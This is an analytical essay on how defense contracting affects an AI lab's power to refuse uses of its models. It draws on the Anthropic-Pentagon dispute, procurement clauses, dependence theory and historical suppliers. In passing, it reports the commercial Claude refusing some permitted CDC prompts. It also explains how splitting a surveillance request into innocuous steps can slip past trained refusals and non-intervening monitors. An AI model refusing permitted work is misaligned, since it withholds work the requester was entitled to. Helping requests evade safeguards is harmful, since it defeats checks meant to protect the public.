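# Does becoming a major government contractor weaken an AI lab's ability to refuse uses of its models?

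## How AI labs sell to defense and intelligence agencies, and where limits on use are set

AI labs are companies that develop large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out tasks on their own. The best known American ones are Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). Most of their customers are businesses and individuals, but they also sell to the government. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The largest of these agencies is the Department of Defense, commonly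 called the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War, or War Department, since September 2025.

Labs also publish usage policies that state what customers may not do with their models. A few of these prohibitions are red lines, uses that a lab says it will not permit for any customer at any price. Two of Anthropic's red lines, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, led to an open break with the Pentagon in February 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts that September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

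Once the government becomes a major customer, an AI lab may lose some of its ability to refuse certain uses of its models, or it may gain a say over those uses that an outsider would never have.

Whether government contracts weaken an AI lab's ability to refuse uses of its models depends partly on how the models are sold. A model can reach an agency by several routes, and the route affects who agrees to the limits on its use, who can check that they are followed and who can remove them.

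### Routes of sale

The simplest way for a lab to sell to an agency is a direct agreement. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced four such agreements, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, though the government may spend far less. The labs were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model works through tasks with many steps. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years.

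A lab that deals directly with an agency can propose its own usage policy and negotiate over it. Once the lab has signed, however, a federal contract may be harder to leave than a commercial one. Trope points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that contracts under the ordinary defense procurement rules oblige the supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, which commercial contracts seldom do. Stopping work also damages the performance record that officials consult when choosing future contractors. Outsiders can rarely read the terms of these agreements. The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for records of the four labs' military work, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

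Much of the use runs through intermediaries instead. Prime contractors, which contract directly with the government, may build a lab's model into their own products. Cloud partners host the model on their own computers and sell access to it. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner platforms in March 2025, four months before the direct award. That date is among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed the break. Other defense contractors sell products containing Claude to the government. The CDAO's 2025 announcement also mentioned an Army workspace that runs on a product from the company Ask Sage, and models inside the Pentagon's own data platforms, such as Advana and the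 Maven Smart System.

On this route the lab may have no contract with the agency at all. For Pentagon work, it was Anthropic's platform partners who agreed to its usage policy, and a limit of that kind binds the agency only if the intermediary writes it into its own contract with the agency. Several companies can stand between the lab and the agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, distinguished four roles when it redrafted its contract clause for AI in June 2026. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes them: the developer trains the model, the operator hosts it, the integrator configures it for a particular job, and the service provider delivers the finished application to officials. One company can fill several of these roles. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding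 Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) adds that some AI providers may not know that they are supporting a federal contract. A lab that doesn't know about the contract has no occasion to refuse the work.

GSA runs the remaining route, the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved products to which it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on August 5, 2025. The Schedule's contract terms are already in place. Agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). A week later, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to agencies in all three branches of government for $1 per agency for up to a year, with free technical help. The revenue at that price was negligible, so the lab was seeking a foothold in government.

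The introductory offers are giving way to ordinary sales. Under an agreement that GSA expected to take effect on October 1, 2026, OpenAI charges agencies half its normal rate for what they use, with no minimum order, for 27 months. Agencies can buy directly, through resellers or on cloud marketplaces, so the routes overlap. The agreement also includes GSA's standard terms for AI. Because nobody negotiates each sale, catalogue buying is quick, and a lab's limits on use depend heavily on the wording of terms that GSA writes for everyone.

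### Classified networks

Much military and intelligence work takes place on classified networks. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified material, including sensitive material that officials call controlled unclassified information, while levels 6 and 7 are classified. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform for unclassified work, opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that the platform was authorized for controlled unclassified information. More than 1.3 million people used it within five months, according to a Pentagon release that also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on networks at levels 6 and 7.

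The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it the Top Secret clearance it needed for classified projects.

A lab has much less power to refuse uses of its model on a classified network than in commercial service. When a business uses a commercial model, each request normally passes through computers run by the lab or its cloud partner, where the lab can look for patterns of misuse, block an answer or close an account. On a classified network, the supplier normally cannot see what officials ask. Anthropic's role ended when it provided the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After that, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The evidence for this is unusually good because the government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but had backed away from that argument by the time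 the district court ruled. This evidence concerns only one lab, and others may have negotiated different arrangements.

AI labs can also have a limited view of how agencies use their models outside classified networks. The first draft of GSA's AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required "eyes off" handling of government data, meaning a supplier's staff could look at the data only when the service or an incident made it strictly necessary. The June redraft kept limits on human access.

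### Three places for a limit

A lab can place a limit on use in the contract, in software that runs beside the model, or in the model itself. The last two are technical limits, known in the field as safeguards. An example shows how differently they work. Suppose an intelligence agency has bought phone-location and purchase records on several million Americans from commercial data brokers. An analyst asks the model to merge the records, profile each person, and list everyone who attended a certain political rally.

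Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. If an analyst requests an excluded use, the request breaches the contract, but the model may still answer it. The district court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. On a classified network, the lab will learn of the breach only if someone with access tells it, and it can then complain, negotiate or go to court.

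In principle, neither side can change a signed policy alone, but the government can make its preferred wording a condition of the next contract. Sometimes it can also add wording to existing contracts. For example, contracting officers can choose to add the October 2026 version of the GSA clause to them, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

**Filters and monitors.** These are separate programs that check requests and answers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene, so a filter might flag the rally request or block the answer before the analyst saw it. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. On that system the analyst would get the list, and a high score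 might be recorded in a log that only the customer could open.

Whoever runs the computers that host a model controls the filters on its use. A lab that hosts its own model can tighten a filter overnight. Once the model runs on a government network, the lab depends on the agency or the prime contractor to install a filter, keep it switched on and read its logs.

**Training.** A lab can also train a model to decline certain requests. This limit applies on any network where the model runs and works without monitoring, so it is the only one of the three that could stop the analyst on a classified system without the customer's cooperation. It is also crude, because the model can judge only from the text it receives. It may be unable to tell whether the records concern Americans or whether a court has authorized the search. An analyst who asks first for a merged table, then for a filter by date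 and place, may never type anything that looks like surveillance.

Trained caution can also block work that nobody objects to. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The company supplies national security customers with Claude Gov instead of the commercial version.

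A lab cannot patch a delivered model like ordinary software, so to change it the lab has to train a new model and replace the old one. The lab decides what goes into the new version, but the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it before approving it, and the customer decides whether to install it. Such replacements are now frequent. In a January strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that new models reach the department within 30 days of their public release, and made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying them.

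### The "any lawful use" clause

The contract term at the center of the dispute over refusals comes from the same memorandum. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic in the fall of 2025, when it told the company that Claude could join GenAI.mil only if the department, its contractors and its subcontractors could use it "for all lawful uses".

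An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one that the lab's usage policy prohibits. In day-to-day work, the government's own lawyers decide whether a use is legal. The analyst with the location records could therefore use the model as long as buying and analyzing the records was legal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the clause because, he argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The wording varies between contracts, and the eight classified-network agreements, for instance, are for "lawful operational use".

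By itself, the clause applies only to the contract and does not oblige a lab to switch off a filter or retrain a model. GSA's first draft, published in March 2026 for civilian purchasing, went further. It gave the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and put that license above any conflicting vendor terms. It also barred the system from refusing to produce output on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", which would have covered filters and perhaps trained refusals as well. But it explicitly did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Under that draft, a lab could have kept its limits on use only by building them into the model before the sale.

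After heavy criticism from industry, GSA removed both the license and the ban on refusals from its June redraft, as Pullin and colleagues record, and limited the government's use to the scope of work in each contract. The final version took effect on October 19, 2026. Where it applies, it generally takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Vendors must tell the government within seven days of any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, and the government may suspend its use of a model at any time. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, which would put it before every lab that sells through that catalogue.

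## What it means to be able to refuse, and what leverage depends on

A lab faced with a clause like GSA's can refuse it in several ways. It can decline to sell, or sell with a use excluded. Once a contract is running, it can try to stop a particular use, or it can leave. Whether a lab "can say no" to the government depends on which of these is meant, because a contract changes what each one requires and what the lab loses by doing it.

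### Four acts of refusal

A lab can decline to sell simply by not signing and finding its revenue elsewhere. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized the district court for ruling in Anthropic's favor but accepted that a company may "decline its business" to the government. Declining is harder for a lab that already holds a contract, because the buyer can tie the new offer to the old one. The Pentagon's demand over GenAI.mil concerned a new deployment. If Anthropic had done no other military work, turning down the terms would probably have ended the matter. Instead the dispute spread to everything the company already sold to the Pentagon.

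A lab can sell its models with a use excluded only if the buyer agrees, as well as any company between the lab and the buyer. A signed exclusion can be quite stable, and Anthropic's two restrictions stood for about two years. But the exclusion is open to negotiation again at every renewal or new deployment.

This act also has the weakest legal footing at present. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority upheld Claude's exclusion because Anthropic had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association, highlights Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.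 If that reading survives, a supplier that excludes a use and is prepared to enforce the exclusion is more exposed than a company that never sold to the department. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

To stop a use during the contract, the lab must learn of it, point to a term that forbids it, and have some way to act. On a classified network it usually has only the term. Ordinary procurement rules may also require it to keep working during the dispute. Even questioning a use can be held against the lab. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said it was evidence of Anthropic's hostility that its leadership had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael identified no action by Anthropic to stop that use, and Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon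 that the company had no objection to it.

To leave, an AI lab needs a way out of the contract and enough other business to survive without it. In Anthropic's case, the contract mostly affected how soon it could leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude if it preferred another vendor. Even once both sides were prepared to part, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

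### The right to refuse and the power to bear the cost

A lab has the right to refuse when law and contract permit it, and the power to refuse when it can survive the consequences. It can have either one without the other. A start-up that earns most of its income from one agency may be legally free to decline the next contract but go bankrupt if it does. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in commercial sales could survive losing any agency's business, but its wealth would not give it the right to refuse if the government compelled delivery under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do in February 2026.

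The wording of a contract affects a lab's right to refuse uses of its models. The contract also affects the lab's power to refuse, because it changes how much each side would lose if the other left. Social scientists have a fairly well-developed account of this kind of dependence.

### Theories of dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and never to a person or group on its own. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A can potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. Dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Since each side usually wants something from the other, there are two equations:

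P(A over B) = D(B on A)
P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The difference between the two is A's power advantage. A lab that earns one percent of its revenue from the Pentagon would have the advantage if the Pentagon had no other model on its classified networks, regardless of the size of either organization.

Emerson thought that unbalanced relationships tend to shift, and his definitions allow four ways to restore balance. The weaker party can want the goods less, find them elsewhere, make the stronger party want more from it, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition. For a lab on the weaker side, these would mean caring less about government work, winning more commercial customers, building a model that officials find hard to give up, or persuading rival labs to refuse the same uses. The Pentagon can use the same methods, and in 2026 it mostly looked for other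 sources.

Emerson also described an easier response, cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that the demand hurts less. In his example, a strictly raised young woman who badly wants to date revises her moral views to suit a young man who has other options. The power imbalance remains, and she is still open to his next demand. In a lab, cost reduction would mean revising the usage policy for sincere reasons, without any threat. Outsiders would have trouble spotting it because the lab would never refuse anything.

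The management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this reasoning to organizations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that organizations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they need. How strongly they comply depends on how important the resource is, who has discretion over it, and how few alternative sources there are. A resource's importance depends on its share of the organization's business and on whether the organization could keep functioning without it. By either measure, the Pentagon's own purchases matter little to a large AI lab. But the Pentagon also has some discretion over whether thousands of defense contractors may use the lab's model in their work, which is a much larger resource.

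In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to dissatisfaction with an organization: leaving (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could credibly leave, although people who can leave very easily may not bother to complain. His account gives reasons both for and against thinking that contracts weaken a lab's ability to refuse. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months, and an outside critic would hardly have had that access. But a supplier that relies on its contract finds it harder to leave, and officials who know this have less reason to listen.

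A fourth source of weakness is money already spent. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian give the example of a printer who installs a press and rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can push the rent down almost to $3,500 before the printer would do better by switching customers, so it can take almost $2,000 a day from the printer. Economists call this hold-up. The larger the gap between what an investment is worth to this buyer and what it is worth to any other, the more the buyer can extract.

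Labs that sell to defense agencies make some investments of this kind. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its clearance and built special models for national security customers, and a hospital or a bank would pay nothing extra for either. An agency can exploit these investments by asking for wider permission to use the models instead of a lower price. Still, a lab's main asset is a general-purpose model that it can sell to almost anyone, so hold-up should be less of a problem for it than for a shipyard that builds nuclear submarines. The agency also has sunk costs from testing the model and building its software around it.

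### A model of the decision

Suppose that an agency which already buys from a lab demands permission for a use the lab opposes. If the lab accepts, it keeps the contract, worth *v*, and bears *k*, the cost of accepting as the lab itself sees it, which includes the harm it expects and the damage to its own purpose. If it refuses, it gains *g*, the goodwill of other customers and of staff, and suffers *p*, whatever penalties the government imposes beyond ending the contract. Accepting is then worth *v* − *k*, and refusing is worth *g* − *p*. The lab refuses when *g* − *p* is larger than *v* − *k*, which rearranges to:

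***k* + *g* > *v* + *p***

All four terms need a common unit. Money will do, though nobody outside the lab, and perhaps nobody inside it, can put a reliable dollar figure on *k*. A red line in the strict sense is in effect a claim that *k* exceeds any *v* + *p* the government could assemble.

The difference between *v* and *p* matters to whether selling to the government weakens a lab's ability to refuse. A lab that loses only *v* ends up roughly where it would have been if it had never sold to the government, minus what it spent to enter that market. If it also suffers *p*, it can end up worse off than a lab that never sold to the government.

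Anthropic's public figures allow a rough calculation. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. The figures for *p* come from a March 2026 court declaration by Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, which the Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes at length. Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue would be at risk if customers stopped using Claude in their Pentagon work but kept using it elsewhere. The loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars" if many of them concluded that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their own government business.

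Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put the company's run rate, which projects current sales over a full year, above $19 billion at the start of March. Sales had grown so quickly that Rao put the company's total revenue since it began selling at only "exceeding $5 billion".

| | Amount | Share of a $19 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contract ceiling, per year | $100 million | 0.5% |
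| 2026 revenue at risk if customers drop Claude from Pentagon work only | hundreds of millions | about 1–5% |
| 2026 revenue at risk if many customers drop Claude altogether | "multiple billions" | 10% or more |

The threatened penalties, *p*, were much larger than the contract's value, *v*. Even if "multiple billions" meant only $2 billion, that is ten times the contract's $200 million ceiling. A lab that saw only a one in ten chance of the government carrying out the threat would still have to count *p* at $200 million, as much as the contract could ever pay. The ceiling understates *v*, since a supplier also hopes for later contracts, but Anthropic's future Pentagon sales would have had to be many times larger than the 2025 agreement to outweigh the penalties.

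Rao's estimate comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to choose high figures because it was seeking emergency relief in court and needed to show serious harm. In an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, the appeals court found the size of the harm "not fully clear". The judges pointed to Amodei's public statement that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected.

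Anthropic's sales also kept growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That does not refute Rao, because the district court blocked the broadest measures on March 26, so the loss he described could not occur in full. Even so, one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that the company was still warning in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, of "significant reputational harm" and of customers who might delay purchases. Prospectuses tend to list every conceivable risk, so this is weak evidence of how large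 the loss was.

Most of the broad estimate depends on other companies' fear of the Pentagon. Rao expected defense contractors, which need the Pentagon far more than they need Claude, to cut their spending on Claude by 50 to 100 percent. The Pentagon's power over those firms therefore gives it power over the lab that sells to them. Officials can raise *p* merely by sounding threatening, whatever a court later decides about their authority. Part of *p* comes with commercial success, because even a lab with no federal contract would be exposed if many of its customers were defense contractors. Still, the Pentagon has much less reason to make a formal finding against a lab whose model runs in no military system.

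The other side of the inequality, *k* + *g*, is harder to measure. The April order mentions evidence for *g*, the benefit of refusing. Amodei told staff that the public saw the company as "the heroes", and its app had climbed to second place in the App Store. But downloads bring in little money compared with business contracts, and there is no published estimate of what employees' loyalty is worth. The evidence for *k* is mainly the company's own declarations. Anthropic wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses, which is a claim that *k* has no upper limit. Its refusal shows only that its leaders judged *k* + *g* to be greater than *v* + *p* at the time. If they were sure of a $2 billion loss, *k* + *g* was worth at least $2.2 billion to them. If they thought that loss had a one in ten chance of happening, $400 million would have been enough.

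The ability to absorb a loss can also change quickly. In March, Rao described a company that had raised more than $60 billion, could not fund its own computing needs, and would suffer badly if investors lost confidence. By October, it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

### The buyer's dependence

A threat to drop a supplier is credible only if the buyer can tolerate replacing it. In February it was not clear that the Pentagon could tolerate replacing Anthropic. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he gave the company a deadline. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that the military was reportedly using Claude in its war with Iran, to help process intelligence and targeting data, and that the six-month phase-out was meant to avoid disrupting critical operations. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the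 company a supply chain risk, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

This kind of leverage lasts only as long as a lab's rivals are worse or equally unwilling, and in 2026 several were at least as good and more willing. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. A March 5 memorandum, quoted by the district court, required the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. The Pentagon later signed its classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google.

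A lab that is hard to replace is less likely to lose its contract but more exposed to an order to perform it. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic as a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to treat it as essential and compel it to deliver without restrictions. The district court found these threats inconsistent, and they did describe Anthropic in contradictory ways, but they make more sense as bargaining. A buyer that can find a substitute loses little by excluding a lab, while a buyer that cannot is tempted to compel it.

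### Evidence for and against

Anthropic refused while it held a contract, so having a contract does not eliminate a lab's ability to refuse. The contract may still have weakened that ability, since a weakened ability can be enough when *k* is high enough. During the same negotiations, Anthropic held out on two restrictions but agreed to drop most of the others. That pattern would be expected if pressure removed the limits for which *k* was modest, but also if Anthropic thought those limits were unnecessary for a military customer.

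Comparisons between labs, and within one lab over time, would be more informative. If contracting weakens a lab's ability to refuse, we would expect labs to loosen their policies shortly before they bid for government work or soon after they win it, while labs not seeking such work would keep theirs unchanged. Contractors would also grant agencies permissions that they still deny to commercial customers with equally lawful purposes. After the government punished one lab, others would generally give way sooner if more of their revenue depended on defense, directly or through contractors.

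If government contracts instead strengthened a lab's ability to refuse, there would also be evidence of it. Suppliers would win written limits that outsiders could not, and agencies would keep to those limits even when they were inconvenient. An agency would drop or change a planned use because a supplier objected, or renew with a lab that had refused it something because it could not do without the model. Or a lab would tighten its own policy because government work had taught its staff about a danger they had not seen before.

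None of these signs is conclusive alone. Labs that seek defense contracts may have had fewer objections from the start, in which case the contracts did not change them. Competition can lead labs to loosen their policies with no government involved, and a sale that a lab quietly declined leaves no record. The order of events can help, because a policy that changed years before a lab bid on any contract can hardly be the result of the bid. The lab's stated reasons help much less, because a lab whose values had shifted in the way Emerson described would give its new reasons sincerely.

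## Earlier suppliers that refused, complied or cut their ties

AI labs have sold models to the Pentagon for only a few years, too short a time to show how such relationships usually end, but older suppliers have longer records. Two university research institutes, a chemical company, a telephone company and several technology firms had to decide whether to let a government use their work in ways that someone inside or outside the organization thought wrong. Their cases differ in how much of the supplier's income came from the government, what officials wanted, which of the four acts of refusal the supplier chose and what consequences it faced, but much less in whether the use went ahead.

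### Laboratories that lived on defense money

The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed guidance systems, which steer missiles, submarines and spacecraft without outside signals. Its systems guided the Apollo missions to the Moon, and from 1957 it designed the guidance for the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The Harvard Crimson (1969) put its Pentagon income at about $27 million a year, half its budget. Much of the rest must have come from NASA. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), the laboratory's own history, reports that it had more than 2,000 employees at the height of the Apollo program, half of them on NASA contracts. The federal government was therefore nearly its only customer.

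MIT itself also had much of its research budget at stake. The Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969, Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon* reported that year.

The protests that began in March 1969 centered on the guidance system for Poseidon, a missile that could carry several warheads. Activists demanded that MIT halt all weapons research. Howard Johnson, MIT's president, rejected the demand but appointed a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff to review the question. That fall, in an attempt to keep selling to the Pentagon while excluding one use, MIT's governing body adopted a narrower rule. MIT would take on no new work designing weapons for operational use, but it could still do research with defense applications.

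The exclusion lasted less than a year. Johnson warned at the start that there might not be enough money to move the laboratories to civilian work, and that MIT might then have to cut its ties with them, The Harvard Crimson reported in October 1969. A new committee, which laboratory staff nicknamed the "Morals Committee", reviewed every research proposal. One proposal was for the guidance of the Navy's next missile, Trident, which the Instrumentation Laboratory considered essential to its future. The committee's doubts delayed the bid. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln Laboratory could operate under the rule but the Instrumentation Laboratory could not, so MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory.

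The laboratory, which MIT had by then renamed after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, became an independent nonprofit corporation on July 1, 1973. Its managers transferred every government contract from MIT to the new corporation. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, helped arrange this and later joined the board. The Trident missile entered service in 1979 with Draper guidance. Some years after the separation, Wiltshire found in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that nuclear guidance still dominated the laboratory's priorities and that protesters still picketed it every week.

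The break was nearly a gain for the laboratory. Morgan and colleagues list quicker decisions and the freedom to charge a fee on contracts and build up reserves as benefits. Their book is a souvenir history and so likely to be favorable, but the Trident contracts support its account. Many of the student activists had wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and change its work, because they foresaw that giving it away would remove the university's only means of changing it.

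The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) followed the same course more quickly. Stanford University set it up in 1946 to do research for businesses, but commercial clients didn't pay enough, and it survived its early years on about $600,000 in advances from the university. A new director then pursued military contracts, which turned an annual loss of $60,000 into a surplus of $325,000. By 1965 the government supplied 82 percent of SRI's revenue, and 78 percent of that came from the military, or about 64 percent of the total (Leslie 1993, *The Cold War and American Science*).

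Protesters objected most strongly to SRI's work on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia. As a compromise, most members of a committee of faculty and students recommended selling SRI to itself on condition that it give up "morally offensive" research of these kinds. SRI's staff had little sympathy for any restriction. On May 13, 1969, Stanford's trustees decided to divest without conditions because they believed special restraints would cripple a first-rate institution. SRI was to pay 1 percent of its operating revenue each year until it had paid $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, that would have taken 43 years.

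Stanford excluded classified research from its campus, but the work moved elsewhere. One of its laboratories closed, and 25 of the laboratory's staff left for SRI with $800,000 in contracts. Flyers in A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, which former activists maintain, advertise a January 1971 demonstration against an electronic warfare briefing at SRI, which had recently separated from Stanford.

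Both universities objected to work that staff at their laboratories were willing to do. The laboratories' reluctance to refuse fits the theory that organizations comply with whoever supplies their income. But the engineers had also chosen to work on missiles, and Draper himself called MIT's review an "inquisition". Dependence and conviction both gave the laboratories reason to continue, so these two cases cannot show which mattered more. They do show that when an owner withdraws over a use it objects to, the work can continue if the customer, staff and contracts all move together.

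### Dow Chemical and napalm

Dow Chemical supplied napalm to the military even though it depended little on government money, which suggests that dependence isn't the only reason suppliers comply. In 1965 the Air Force wanted a new kind of napalm, a jellied gasoline that sticks to whatever it burns. The formula used polystyrene, a plastic that Dow made in large quantities, and the government asked Dow to bid. Dow and another company, United Technology, won an order for 75,000 tons, according to CNNMoney's *Efficiency in death* (2011). By 1967 Dow was the only producer.

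The company's president that year, H. D. Doan, wrote in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow* that napalm had brought in about $5 million the year before, less than half of one percent of sales. All of Dow's government business came to less than five percent. He wrote that the board had reconsidered the napalm contract after the protests began and concluded that it had to continue. In his view, Dow should make what American soldiers needed in wartime if it was able to.

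Doan said Dow would stop supporting the government if despotic leaders tried to turn the country from its historic purposes. This limit covered the kind of government Dow would supply, but did not restrict how an acceptable government could use napalm. He relied on assurances from the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff about the protesters' main charge, that napalm was being used indiscriminately against civilians.

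In the inequality *k* + *g* > *v* + *p*, the contract's value *v* was trivial, and there is no sign that the government threatened a penalty *p*. Dow kept selling because its directors thought the use was right, which makes *k*, the drawback of accepting, zero or less. The protests could have raised *g*, the goodwill from refusing, but Doan detected no effect on sales, and early in the interview season more students were signing up for job interviews than the year before. He worried mainly about the long run, when Dow might be known only as the company that made napalm.

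Dow stopped making napalm when its contract ended in the spring of 1969, and told almost nobody. Time's *Dow Drops Napalm* reported that Notre Dame students locked up a Dow recruiter months later to protest napalm. Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm* says Dow lost the contract, but that it is unclear whether the campaign was the reason. A company that wanted to stop production without offending the Pentagon could have bid too high, and outsiders could not have told that from an ordinary lost bid. Napalm remained in use in Vietnam for years afterward.

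### Requests for communications data

Critics of government contracting most often cite Qwest, a large American telephone company, as a warning. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, claimed that it lost other contracts because it refused one request. On February 27, 2001, he went to the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to discuss a $100 million project. Officials there also raised a second matter, which is blacked out in the court papers. Nacchio's lawyer later said that the government wanted the phone records of Qwest's customers without a warrant or approval from the special court that oversees intelligence surveillance. CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?* reports the lawyer's account that Qwest refused because it had concluded that the request broke privacy law, while AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth complied.

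There is reasonable evidence that Qwest refused. A former Qwest executive, James Payne, told the FBI in 2006 that the NSA pressed its request for months. According to the interview transcript that Harper's (2007) cites, Nacchio answered that he could not go against his general counsel's advice, but might comply if the agency found a legal way. Qwest objected only to the legality of the use, and it relied on its own lawyers to judge that. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's lawyers would ordinarily make that judgment, so such a clause could have overridden Qwest's refusal while appearing to respect its legal concern.

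The claim of retaliation is much weaker. Nacchio had expected Qwest to win a contract in the NSA's Groundbreaker program, but in July 2001 the agency awarded it to a group of other companies. He accused the NSA of retaliation while fighting insider trading charges, and the accusation suited his defense that he had sold $52 million of stock while believing that secret contracts would raise the company's revenue. The jury convicted him on 19 counts without hearing about the contracts. The trial judge had barred the retaliation argument, and the Tenth Circuit (2008) agreed that the classified evidence could not help him, because having undisclosed good news does not excuse trading on undisclosed bad news. No court had to decide whether the NSA had punished Qwest.

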